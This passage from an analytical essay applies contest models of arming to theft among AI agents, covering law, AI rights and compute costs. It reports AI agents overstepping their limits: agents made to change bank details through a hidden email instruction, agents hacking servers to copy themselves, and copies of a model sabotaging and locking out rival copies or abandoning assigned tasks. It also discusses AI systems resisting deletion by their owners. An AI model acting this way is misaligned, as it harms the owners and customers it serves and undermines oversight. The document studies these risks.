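Language models are also not very wary. In a release from NIST (2026), the US standards agency, Apostol Vassilev says that a single patch probably won't keep such a model safe for good. He describes the aim as making new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. That would bring back the contest, since the outcome would depend on how much each side spends.

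Designers can avoid some of this contest by keeping text from strangers away from agents that have the power to act. Alhindi built a team of five agents that paid a firm's suppliers, and sent it an email with a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details. One agent read the email and passed the instruction on. In 7 of 40 runs, the team changed the details. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, the instruction never reached an agent. This works when a team needs only a few fixed facts, but an agent that negotiates has to read what the other side writes.

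Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, accept that outsiders will influence an agent, and they try to limit the damage. The agent writes its actions as code, and a compiler rejects any code that would use a capability the agent doesn't hold. The agent can then work on a secret document without being able to send the contents anywhere. But an agent that trades needs permission to transfer property, and a persuasive stranger can exploit that permission.

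### The owner of the hardware

All these rules depend on a machine that someone owns. The proofs about seL4 assume that the hardware works correctly and that the system starts up as intended. *Markets and Computation* similarly concedes that if one program runs inside another, the outer program can ignore the rules that protect the inner one. The machine's owner has even more control, and can read its memory, replace its software or switch it off.

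In 1988, Miller and Drexler knew of no secure way for machines that distrusted each other to exchange currency without a bank they both trusted. Cryptocurrencies have since reduced the need for such a bank by having many separately owned computers keep the same ledger. Duettmann sees them as a useful test of security, because thieves attack them constantly and insecure software doesn't last. But a shared ledger protects the tokens recorded on it, not the processor an agent needs to run on.

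Encryption could partly protect an agent from the owner of the machine it runs on. Foresight Institute describes methods for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, so the owner can't read it, but calls large-scale use prohibitively expensive for now. Even if the price fell, the owner could still cut off the agent's compute.

Miller and Drexler thought that a market of this kind would have no problem of keeping enforcers in check, because encapsulation would rule out force. That is true only between programs on a machine whose owner follows the rules. The owner is then a higher authority that protects property, so the programs are not in anarchy as Hirshleifer defines it. Even if two agents on the same machine cannot rob each other, its owner could rob both, and no rule inside the machine would prevent it.

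## The case that human law still governs AI agents

On a third view of AI agents, economic models should not start by assuming that there is no higher authority, because almost every agent acts through people and companies that answer to the law. On this view, the power of courts over those people and companies matters more than anything about the agents themselves. The owner of a machine could rob the agents that run on it, but the owner is usually a company with a registered name and a bank account, and a court can order it to give the goods back. Courts can also give orders to the people who use agents and to the firms that handle their payments.

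If this is right, theft among agents is an ordinary crime problem. Some agents would steal, as some people do, but most owners would spend far less than half their resources on arms. The view depends on whether courts can find someone responsible for what an agent does and make that person pay.

### The people behind an agent

An agent that steals needs a computer to run on, accounts to act through and somewhere to keep what it steals. Companies usually provide all three. If a court orders the hosting company to switch the agent off, its skill at fighting other agents won't protect it.

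Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that markets work well only with legal rules in place, and that even voluntary trade depends on property and contract law. Courts can apply those rules only if they know who the parties are. In ancient Athens, only citizens could own land or use the courts to enforce a contract, and citizenship required registration. Today a firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there. AI agents have no such registration system, so although Hadfield and Koh think law is essential to an economy of agents, they don't think present institutions are ready for one.

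They describe two ways to fill the gap. Governments could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is accountable for everything the agent does. But few legal systems hold people liable for things they could not have foreseen or prevented, and owners are giving agents ever more general instructions, such as to make a million dollars. Alternatively, an agent could become a legal person, like a corporation. It could then sue and be sued in its own name, and would need assets that a court could seize.

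Legal personhood for AI agents could make theft more profitable if the agents had few assets of their own. Suppose a raid succeeds half the time and brings in 40 when it does, while honest work earns 10. If the owner must pay damages of 100 after a failed raid, the raid loses 30 on average. If the agent alone is liable and has assets of 5, the raid earns 17.5 on average, which is more than honest work. An owner could set up a new agent with little money for each raid, much as people use shell companies.

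The first approach needs a reliable link between agents and people. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding. It involves verifying a person's or company's identity and tying it to a particular agent or its actions, as a number plate ties a car to a driver. The identity need not be public, since an intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action. They also propose rollbacks, which would let a service void or undo an agent's actions.

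Parts of this already exist. Banks must identify their customers, and an agent that logs in to its user's account leaves a trail to that user. But Chan and colleagues point out that some services know their users only by a pseudonym, and that there is no comparable check when one agent deals with another. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described identity schemes for agents as at an early stage and said it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

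### How courts would deal with theft by an agent

US federal law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Amazon had won an order that stopped an agent made by the AI company Perplexity from shopping on Amazon's site for users. In August 2026, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the order because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of hacking laws, as Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. In September the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

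Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) says in its headline that, under the ruling, an agent can't violate hacking law but its user might. The ruling supports the third view, because a person can still be liable for what the agent does. It also moves responsibility away from the developer, who often has more money and more control over how the agent behaves. However, the ruling came at a preliminary stage and concerned an agent that was doing what its users wanted. Hacking offences generally require intent, and someone who only told an agent to earn money may not have intended a break-in.

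A victim can also sue for compensation, which often doesn't require proof of intent. But Hadfield and Koh explain that a person who acts through a human agent is normally liable only for what falls within the agent's actual or apparent authority. If a company's purchasing agent broke into a supplier's account, the company could argue that it had never authorised the break-in. The law on defective products is stricter, but it too has exceptions for behaviour that nobody could foresee.

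In April 2026, *AI Identity* (2026) found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk but does not settle who is responsible when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Victims can still rely on the general law of theft, negligence and contract, so they can sue, but the gap makes the outcome uncertain.

In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the news outlet Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That would cover an agent that stole without being told to. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

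Courts can also pursue stolen property before anyone has identified the thief. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A court in Abu Dhabi then ordered a freeze on up to $6.5 billion of the unidentified thieves' assets, according to *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* (Malinga, 2026). Binance can serve the order through the blockchains themselves, and other exchanges can see which wallets to freeze from a constantly updated list of 26,000 addresses. The order is directed at the people behind the theft, but an exchange can freeze a listed wallet without knowing who controls it. A list like this could therefore help a victim recover what an AI agent had stolen.

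Malinga reports that the FBI seized or restrained more than $1.2 billion, or 19% of the total, while Sinkewicz (2026), in *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto*, puts the figure at more than $2.7 billion, or 43%. The two figures may measure different things, and frozen money has not necessarily been returned. But either amount would be a substantial loss for the thieves within about two weeks.

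### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

The prosecution of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno is probably the closest a criminal court has come to judging a raid by one program on another. Prosecutors accused the brothers of stealing $25 million in 12 seconds in April 2023 by targeting trading bots, programs that buy and sell automatically, on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The brothers found a bug in software used by most of the network's validators, which check transactions before adding them to the public ledger. Prosecutors said the brothers used the bug to lure the bots into a trap and drain their owners' accounts.

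A jury heard the case in late 2025 and could not agree on a verdict. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reports that jurors repeatedly asked for definitions of terms such as "unlawful" and "intentional", and that one told a prosecutor they couldn't agree on how to apply the law. Prosecutors wanted a second trial. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that the brothers asked the judge to throw out the charges, and that Coin Center, a pro-cryptocurrency think tank, called the prosecution a "radical" attempt to impose a new code of conduct on validators.

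On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. Fraud requires a false statement about something that matters, and she found no evidence that they had made one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She added that their transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct".

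The case supports part of the third view. The authorities identified the people behind the software, arrested them and put them on trial, but prosecutors failed to fit the raid into an existing crime. Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers had committed some other crime that prosecutors had not charged. Hacking law would more obviously apply to an agent that broke into a private account, but if an agent found a similar bug in a public trading system, its owner could make the same defence. The acquittal also came more than three and a half years after the trades, which is a long time for a victim whose agents trade every few seconds.

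### Adding courts to the model

Software protects property by making it impossible to take, while courts mostly return it afterwards. In the two-party model, these turn out to have the same effect. Suppose that after each contest a court returns a fraction s of whatever each party lost to the other. The first party keeps a share p1 of its own output in the contest, and the court then returns a fraction s of the rest. It also keeps a fraction 1 − s of what it took from the second party. Its consumption is

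V1 = (R − G1) × [p1 + s(1 − p1)] + (1 − s) × p1 × (R − G2)

The expression in square brackets equals s + (1 − s)p1, so this becomes

V1 = s(R − G1) + (1 − s) × p1 × (2R − G1 − G2)

This is the same as the earlier formula for output that is partly out of reach. When m = 1, the arms share is therefore again (1 − s)/2. Solving the same condition for other values of m, up to 2, gives

G/R = m(1 − s) / [1 + s + m(1 − s)]

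| Fraction of output protected or returned (s) | Arms share, m = 1 | Arms share, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10% |

The same courts achieve less when contests are more decisive. If courts recovered the proportions that the authorities caught in the Binance case, the arms share at m = 1 would be 40% or 29%. These figures are only illustrative, since one theft is weak evidence about the average.

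The formula treats courts as free and instant, and leaves out fines and prison, which would deter theft further. It also applies the same s to everything a party might lose. After the Peraire-Bueno acquittal, s may be close to 1 for money in a bank and close to 0 for money exposed to a bug in a public trading system, in which case thieves would concentrate on whatever the law protects least.

### Rights for AI systems

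In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) think that laws aimed at owners will fail once AI systems are roughly as capable as people and can act without human oversight. Under present law, an AI system is property with no rights or duties of its own, and its owner can change or delete it at will. They expect an AI system with goals its owner dislikes would have reason to resist, and that the authorities would side with the owner.

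They describe this as a game between two players, one representing all humans and the other all AI systems. Each player either attacks, by trying to disable the other permanently, or ignores the other and pursues its own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

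A side that attacks gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side ignores it. So both attack, and each gets a third of what it would have got from peace. The result depends only on the ranking of the payoffs, but that ranking depends on assuming that attack has the advantage over defence. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce other games, and say they chose this game partly because it is the hardest to escape.

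Threatening to punish AI systems wouldn't help much, they argue, because the systems already expect to be switched off. A right not to be deleted might help, but only in some cases. Humans would in effect be giving up part of the 5,000 they would get from a one-sided attack. AI systems would submit only if they received more than 1,000, and humans would prefer this to leaving AI systems alone only if humans kept more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if the total is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999. Humans could also revoke the right later, especially if they feared that AI systems were about to become stronger than humans.

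Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But they could rely on small contracts, such as one exchanging computing power for a new vaccine. In the model, each trade gives both sides 3, far less than the 5,000 a side could gain by attacking. But trade can continue indefinitely unless an attack ends it, and after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001.

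This calculation leaves out discounting, which they say would only increase the number of trades required. That is true only if the parties discount each round very little. Otherwise, no number of trades is enough. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.99, trade is worth at most 300. With one trade a day, a δ of 0.9994 means valuing next year at about 80% of this year, which is not unusually patient. The argument therefore works best if trades are frequent, or large compared with what an attacker could seize.

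Peace is also not the only stable outcome in their final game. A side that expects to be attacked still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading, so each side keeps the peace only if it expects the other to do so. Salib and Goldstein argue that law works partly by helping millions of people know what to expect of one another, so it may help here. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among humans. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. It is unknown whether AI systems would respond the same way.

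The game doesn't directly model theft between agents, since it treats all AI systems as a single player. But the proposed rights would affect such theft too. At present, a court can protect what an agent holds only as its owner's property. An agent with rights could itself sue a thief, and would have something to lose if a victim sued it.

### When anarchy returns

The third view fails where courts can recover almost nothing, so that s is close to zero. The evidence on how often this would happen with agents is mostly single cases.

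One way is for an agent to have no identifiable owner. The gaps in identity systems that Chan and colleagues describe make this possible, particularly when agents deal directly with other agents, but they don't show how many agents lack an identifiable owner. The people behind the Binance theft, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, were still unidentified when the court made its order. Victims of ordinary thefts can expect less help from investigators.

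An agent might also earn its own money and rent its own computer, leaving nobody to sue. This isn't legally possible yet because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, an AI company owns everything its systems earn, but in practice an agent could hold cryptocurrency that its owner didn't know about. OpenAI was paying for the compute of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so they were not self-funding. A self-funding agent would still need a host. When the FBI seized money from the Binance theft, it also went after cloud services that North Korean hackers had allegedly used in another campaign. A self-funding agent would be beyond the law's reach only if its host were too, or if the host didn't know what the agent was doing.

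Hostile jurisdictions are the best documented of these problems. US authorities attribute the Binance theft to North Korea, which is unlikely to hand over its hackers. They have also linked North Korea to a separate campaign that stole more than $400 million. Courts elsewhere can still freeze the money when it passes through an exchange that obeys them, so s is lower in such cases but not zero.

Small losses may be the easiest problem to overlook. Suppose a lawsuit costs 1,000 and recovers 90% of what the victim lost. Nobody would then sue over a loss of less than about 1,100. An agent could collect a million by taking 100 from each of 10,000 victims, none of whom would have a reason to sue alone. Human thieves can do this too, but an agent with many copies could do it with much less labour. Prosecutors or a group lawsuit could combine the claims if somebody noticed the pattern.

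Finally, the enforcer may be one of the contenders. North Korea, for example, is the state that would have to punish the hackers, but it benefits from what they steal. The operator of a trading platform can likewise cheat the agents that use it. And if an AI system has no rights, even an honest court will side with its owner against it.

The model shows what happens when the law protects only one party. Suppose that both have 10 units and m = 1, that a court fully protects the first party's output, and that the second party's output is open to contest. The first party consumes 10 − G1, plus a share p1 of the second party's output, 10 − G2. The second party consumes the rest of its own output. Setting the gain from one more unit of arms equal to the loss for each party gives

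G2 × (10 − G2) / (G1 + G2)^2 = 1

G1 × (10 − G2) / (G1 + G2)^2 = G2 / (G1 + G2)

The solution is G1 = 1.7 and G2 = 2.8. The protected party still arms because it can raid the other party without risking its own output. It consumes 11.1 units and the unprotected party consumes 4.5. If the court protected both, each would consume 10, so the protected party would lose from any reform that extended this protection to the other.

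## Copied fighters and the cost of compute

Secure software and courts limit what a thief can take, but copying makes thieves cheaper to send. A state that wants another thousand soldiers has to recruit, train and feed them, whereas the owner of a capable agent can duplicate it. In the ratio form of the model, cheaper fighters don't change the arms share if both sides have them. Copying does much more damage if each copy starts to fight for itself rather than for its owner.

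### What a copy costs

A copied agent can attack or defend only while it is running, and running it uses compute that could have produced something. The trade-off between arms and output therefore remains, because each fighter reduces output by what its compute would otherwise have produced.

Running costs are falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, notes that OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question, and that by mid-2026 another OpenAI model scored about the same for 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper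 faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute, so an agent of a given ability needs less compute each year.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a somewhat slower fall in cost, 5- to 10-fold a year, but cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the test. None of these figures comes from a contest between agents, so the cost of a given level of skill at attack may have fallen at a different rate.

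Even if copies become cheaper, there may be no spare compute. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, discusses emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of human brains, but the economics applies to any software that can do a job. As long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs to rent, someone will run another one. This raises rents and lowers wages until the two are equal. At that point, running another fighter means running one fewer worker. Spending at AI companies fits this picture so far. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

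An agent could avoid paying for compute by copying itself onto someone else's machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) tested whether agents could break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the agent refused, the success rate rose from 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The best open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, succeeded 33% of the time. In one trial, an open-weight model spread from its first machine to three more, in different countries, in under three hours.

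These were easy targets, each with a single flaw and no further defences. The Claude models also installed an open-weight model instead of themselves, because they have no access to their own files. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly describes progress on the skills needed for self-replication, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

Even an agent that replicates perfectly needs hardware for each copy. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, each copy needed at least one high-end processor, which the agent took. In the model, that is a successful raid, which adds to the thief's R and subtracts from the victim's.

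### Switching between work and fighting

A farmer who becomes a soldier needs training and can't bring in the harvest in the meantime. A processor can switch immediately from running an agent that writes software to running one that attacks it, and the same model may do both, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. More compute also makes agents better attackers. AISI reported in 2026 that agents succeeded more often at cyber tasks when it raised their compute limit. An agent's arms are therefore mostly compute used for attacks, though some, such as stolen passwords and knowledge of unfixed flaws, still take time to build up.

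Switching compute quickly between production and defence could reduce waste. Suppose that raids take up a tenth of the time and that a defender needs 5 of its 10 units of compute to resist one. If it can switch when a raid starts, it diverts an average of 0.5 units from production instead of 5. But this works only if the defender notices the raid before it ends. Switching also removes a warning sign. A state can often see its neighbour mobilising, but a data centre running agents that attack may look from outside much like one running agents that write software.

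### When fighters become cheaper for both sides

Let c be the compute needed to run one fighter, so that a side spending G on arms has G/c fighters. In the ratio form, the first side's chance of winning is

p1 = (G1/c)^m / [(G1/c)^m + (G2/c)^m] = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m)

The compute needed per fighter, c, cancels out, so each side still puts m/(m + 1) of its compute into arms. Suppose each side has 10 units of compute and m = 1. If a fighter needs one unit, each side runs 5 fighters and consumes 5 units. If a fighter needs only a hundredth of a unit, each side runs 500, but the odds are still even and each side still consumes 5 units.

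The logistic form gives a different answer, because there the gap between the two forces matters and not their ratio. If a unit of compute runs five times as many fighters, any given gap in compute becomes a gap five times as large in fighters. The sensitivity k therefore rises in proportion as fighters get cheaper. Each side arms with R − 1/k, or not at all if that is negative, and consumes 1/k when it does arm. With R = 10:

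| Sensitivity (k) | Arms on each side | Consumption on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 |

At k = 0.1 the two sides are barely at peace. If the cost of fighters halves, each side puts half its compute into arms. If the cost then falls to a fifth of that level, each side has a tenth of its compute left for production.

Cheaper agents also do more work, but this doesn't change how much each side arms. If each unit of compute produces b units of output, the gain from arming and the output given up both rise in proportion to b. In the ratio form with m = 1, agents that become five times better at both working and fighting raise each side's consumption from 5 to 25. In the logistic form, starting from k = 0.2, the same improvement leads each side to increase its arms from 5 to 9 units, leaving one unit of compute to produce 5 units of output. Consumption stays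 at 5 because the extra arming cancels the gain in productivity.

The refuges that Hirshleifer associated with the logistic form may well exist for agents, since an owner can keep backups offline and spread files over many machines. But cheap copies would also make searching cheaper, and the loser's safety depends partly on searching being expensive. So peace is possible in this form of the model, but it may not last if fighters are cheap.

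### When only one side has cheap fighters

Now suppose that only the first side's fighters become cheaper, by a factor of a. With m = 1, its chance of winning is aG1/(aG1 + G2). Write Y for the total output, 2R − G1 − G2. Setting the gain from one more unit of arms equal to the loss for each side gives

G2 × Y = G1 × (aG1 + G2)

aG1 × Y = G2 × (aG1 + G2)

Dividing one equation by the other gives G2² = aG1², so G2 is √a times G1. If a = 100, the side whose fighters each need more compute puts ten times as much compute into arms as its rival. It still has only a tenth as many fighters, so its rival gets 10/11 of the output, or about 91%.

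Total arming doesn't change. Substituting G2 = 10G1 into the first equation gives Y = 11G1, which is also the total the two sides put into arms, so half of all resources still go to arms. If each side has 10 units, the first puts 0.9 into arms and the second puts in 9.1. Together they produce 10, of which the first consumes 9.1 and the second 0.9.

The same formula gave the unproductive side two-thirds of the output in an earlier example, because each side's share depends on how much output it gives up per fighter. A side whose fighters each need one-hundredth as much compute as its rival's consumes 9.1, less than the 10 it would have had under secure property. At m = 1, it can't consume more than 10, however little compute its fighters need, because its rival moves compute out of production and leaves little to take. Even a dominant side could therefore gain from a court that reliably enforced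 property rights.

A hundredfold gap in cost per fighter probably would not last between well-funded contenders. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, and in July 2026 AISI put the lag at four to seven months. If the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, a contender that stays six and a half months behind pays about four times as much per fighter and gets a third of the output. If the cost falls only fivefold a year, it gets 39%. At the faster rate, a hundredfold gap would require a lag of nearly two years. This conversion is rough because it treats a lag in capability as a lag in cost.

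### When there are more contenders

So far the number of contenders has stayed at two, however many fighters each one runs. Copying could also raise the number of contenders. With N of them, the ratio form gives each one a share equal to its own G^m divided by the sum of everyone's. If all of them arm equally, one more unit of arms raises a contender's share by m(N − 1)/(N²G). The pile is N(R − G), and the contender bears only 1/N of the output it gives up. At the best choice,

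m(N − 1)/(N²G) × N(R − G) = 1/N

which simplifies to m(N − 1)(R − G) = G, and therefore

G/R = m(N − 1) / [1 + m(N − 1)]

| Number of contenders (N) | Arms share, m = 0.5 | Arms share, m = 1 | Arms share, m = 1, nine-tenths of output secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | 98% | 99% | 10% |

With 100 contenders, the other 99 would take all but a hundredth of what one produces, so each loses little by not working and almost nobody works. At m = 1, each contender consumes R/N, so Hirshleifer's condition that incomes stay above the survival minimum soon fails as N grows. An agent that needs a tenth of its compute to keep itself running can survive if there are 10 such contenders in total, but not if there are 11.

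The last column adds the protection from the earlier sections. If a fraction s of each party's output cannot be seized, the same steps with m = 1 give an arms share of (1 − s)(N − 1)/N, which never exceeds 1 − s. Good locks or courts therefore lower the arms share by more when there are many contenders. With 100 contenders, protecting nine-tenths of output cuts the arms share from 99% to about 10%.

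The formula applies when everyone can raid everyone else. Agents that can reach only a few others would arm less, and if each faced a single rival, the share would return to what it is with two agents.

Low decisiveness may also offer less protection once copies are cheap. When m is below 1, each extra unit of arms adds less than the one before, but an owner could avoid this by sending in many small fighters instead of one large one, if each has its own chance of winning. With m = 0.5, dividing the same arms among 100 separate fighters makes them count for ten times as much. If both sides divide their arms into the smallest useful units, each side's strength depends on how many units it has. The contest then works as if m were 1, and the arms share rises from 33% to 50%. This would apply to copies that look for separate ways into a system, but not to copies that must attack together.

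### Why copies might act as one

Suppose two owners each run 50 copies, and m = 1. If each owner's copies act as one, there are two contenders and the arms share is 50%. If every copy fights for itself, there are 100 contenders and the share is 99%. Much of copying's effect on the model therefore depends on whether an owner's copies count as one contender or many.

Shulman argues that copies of an emulation would come to act as a single unit. All copies of a saved emulation start with the same motives, so an owner can test a few of them exhaustively and know what the rest are like. Experience might later change a copy's values, but the owner can delete it after a short time and start a fresh one from the same saved state. Copies that accept deletion for the sake of the group would form what Shulman calls a superorganism, whose members could cooperate without any law to make them do so.

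A superorganism would also be a formidable enemy. Shulman imagines a power that could destroy its rival with a first strike but would lose 90% of its own members to retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for a population of individuals who want to live, but temporary for a superorganism, which could run new copies on new hardware. Shulman expects competition to favour such groups because, when wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a small advantage lets one lineage price out the others.

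AI agents look easier to unite than emulations. An emulation would inherit a human wish to survive, while owners routinely start today's agents from the same saved model and end them when a task is done. If, as Hendrycks predicts, competition favours agents that preserve themselves, this advantage would weaken.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model of groups can be used to measure the benefit of unity. Members decide separately how much to contribute to a fight over a fixed prize, and the members of the winning group may then fight over how to divide it. With 100 copies and m = 1, the model's formulas give the following results.

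| How the copies behave | Part of the prize spent on fighting |
|---|---|
| Each copy fights for itself | 99% |
| Two teams of 50, each acting as one | 50% |
| Two teams of 50 whose members bear their own costs and split any winnings equally | 1% |
| Two teams of 50 whose members bear their own costs and fight over any winnings | 98% |

Agents fight least when they are split into two teams whose members free-ride. Each member pays for its own effort but receives only a fiftieth of what that effort wins, so hardly anyone fights. If the members can't agree on how to split the winnings, however, nearly all the waste occurs within the winning team instead.

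Free-riding teams would not survive competition with united ones. By the same formulas, a team that acts as one would get 98% of the prize against a team of 50 free-riders, and the two teams' combined spending would be about 2% of the prize's value. This supports Shulman's prediction that unity would spread, at least when groups compete by force.

### Why copies might not

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain and don't guarantee good coordination. In nature and in business, close loyalty is common in small units, such as a team or a firm, and rare in large ones, such as a nation. Copies that do different jobs have to learn different things, and an owner may be unable to merge what they have learned into one mind. Repeatedly resetting every copy to the same state avoids that problem but loses the improvements. Hanson accepts that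 workers copied from the same trained original would coordinate somewhat better than other workers.

Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains more cheaply. Emulations would need protection from other people's copies in any case, and extending that protection to cover copies of their own mind would cost little more. This argument is persuasive where someone enforces property rights. Nobody does under anarchy, so this alternative to loyalty is unavailable and Shulman's argument is stronger.

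Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides the best evidence on how copies behave. Some of its experiments with groups of agents support Hanson's point that a common purpose isn't enough. In one, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and each agent held some facts that the others lacked. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17% to 36% of the time. When larger groups built a computer game together, agents on older models produced hundreds of conflicting changes that never made it into the game. Some newer models avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, though the most recent, Sonnet 5, shared code successfully.

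### Identical choices

Anthropic also found that agents running the same model tend to make the same choices. When 30 of them started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. When each agent in a group had to create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

Agents that choose alike can still have separate interests. The model already assumes that identical contenders make identical choices, and they arm anyway because each takes the other's arms as given. If each agent instead reasoned that its copies would do whatever it did, all of them would choose the same G and each would consume R − G, so the best choice would be G = 0.

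The experiments don't show agents reliably reasoning this way. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which hurt them all. But in a pricing game, agents each pursuing the highest profit kept prices up together, even after Anthropic removed every channel for private messages. They could still see one another's prices on a public board, so they may have been responding to those prices instead of relying on their similarity.

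Another experiment resembles a contest with many contenders. Agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs through, they flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The agents' similarity made things worse here, because they all came up with the same wasteful tactic at once.

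Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different histories and developers, but still to behave more alike than people would.

### Searching together and searching alone

If copies that work together fight much better than copies that work alone, owners have another reason to unite them. Anthropic compared cooperating and independent agents at finding software flaws, a task that both attackers and defenders perform. It gave 45 cooperating agents the same instructions, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search, and had them check one another's findings. It assigned the independent agents to particular parts of the same projects. It measured effort in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, as a rough guide to the compute used.

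| | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 coordinating agents | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The coordinating agents found three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core code, and roughly half of the coordinating agents' finds lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods did about equally well per token. Most of the difference may therefore come from the freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find, which an owner could also give to agents working alone.

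Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so an owner would get more from using both methods than from choosing one. The coordinating agents also built tools and specialised, and Anthropic predicts that this will eventually beat uncoordinated searching. For now, the experiment gives little reason to think that coordinating copies get much more out of each unit of compute. The coordinating agents found flaws at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that twice the compute would have found about twice as many. How much a larger stock of flaws would improve an attacker's chances depends partly on whether one attack works on many targets, which the experiment didn't measure.

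### Copies with different instructions

Agents running the same model readily fight one another if their owners want different things. Anthropic tested this after seeing such behaviour in real use. It had three copies of one model translate the same program, each into a different language, and didn't tell any copy about the other two. Every model it tested soon began to sabotage the other copies' work and protect its own. Agents locked one another out of the system and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work.

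These copies had the same training, and probably the same values in Shulman's sense, but their instructions made them three contenders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, had similar goals and mostly helped one another. In both cases, the agents' goals predict their behavior better than whether they were copies. A thousand copies of a model may therefore count as one contender if a company runs them all for its own business, but as a thousand if a developer rents them to a thousand competing customers.

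That number can also fall during a conflict. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although some agents locked the others out first and relented later. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program run best, and the losers gave up their assigned task, which customers paying for those agents might not have wanted.

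## Attack and defence of digital property

In the model so far, a unit of arms works equally well for taking and for guarding. That assumption fits soldiers, who can do either, but it fits computer security less well, because a tool such as a software patch or a stolen password serves only one of these purposes. When owners and thieves need different tools, an owner can be safe without threatening anybody.

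### Weapons and fortifications

Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguished offensive weapons from fortifications. They focused on a "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody spends anything on weapons and property is fully secure. The basic ratio model has no such outcome.

According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, Grossman and Kim used a contest success function that gives one side's arms more weight than the other's. If an owner spends H on defence and an attacker spends G, a simple function of this kind gives the attack a chance of success of

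θG / (H + θG)

Here θ is the attack advantage. If the attacker and the owner spend the same amount, the attack succeeds one time in three at θ = 0.5, half the time at θ = 1, and two times in three at θ = 2.

### When a thief stays away

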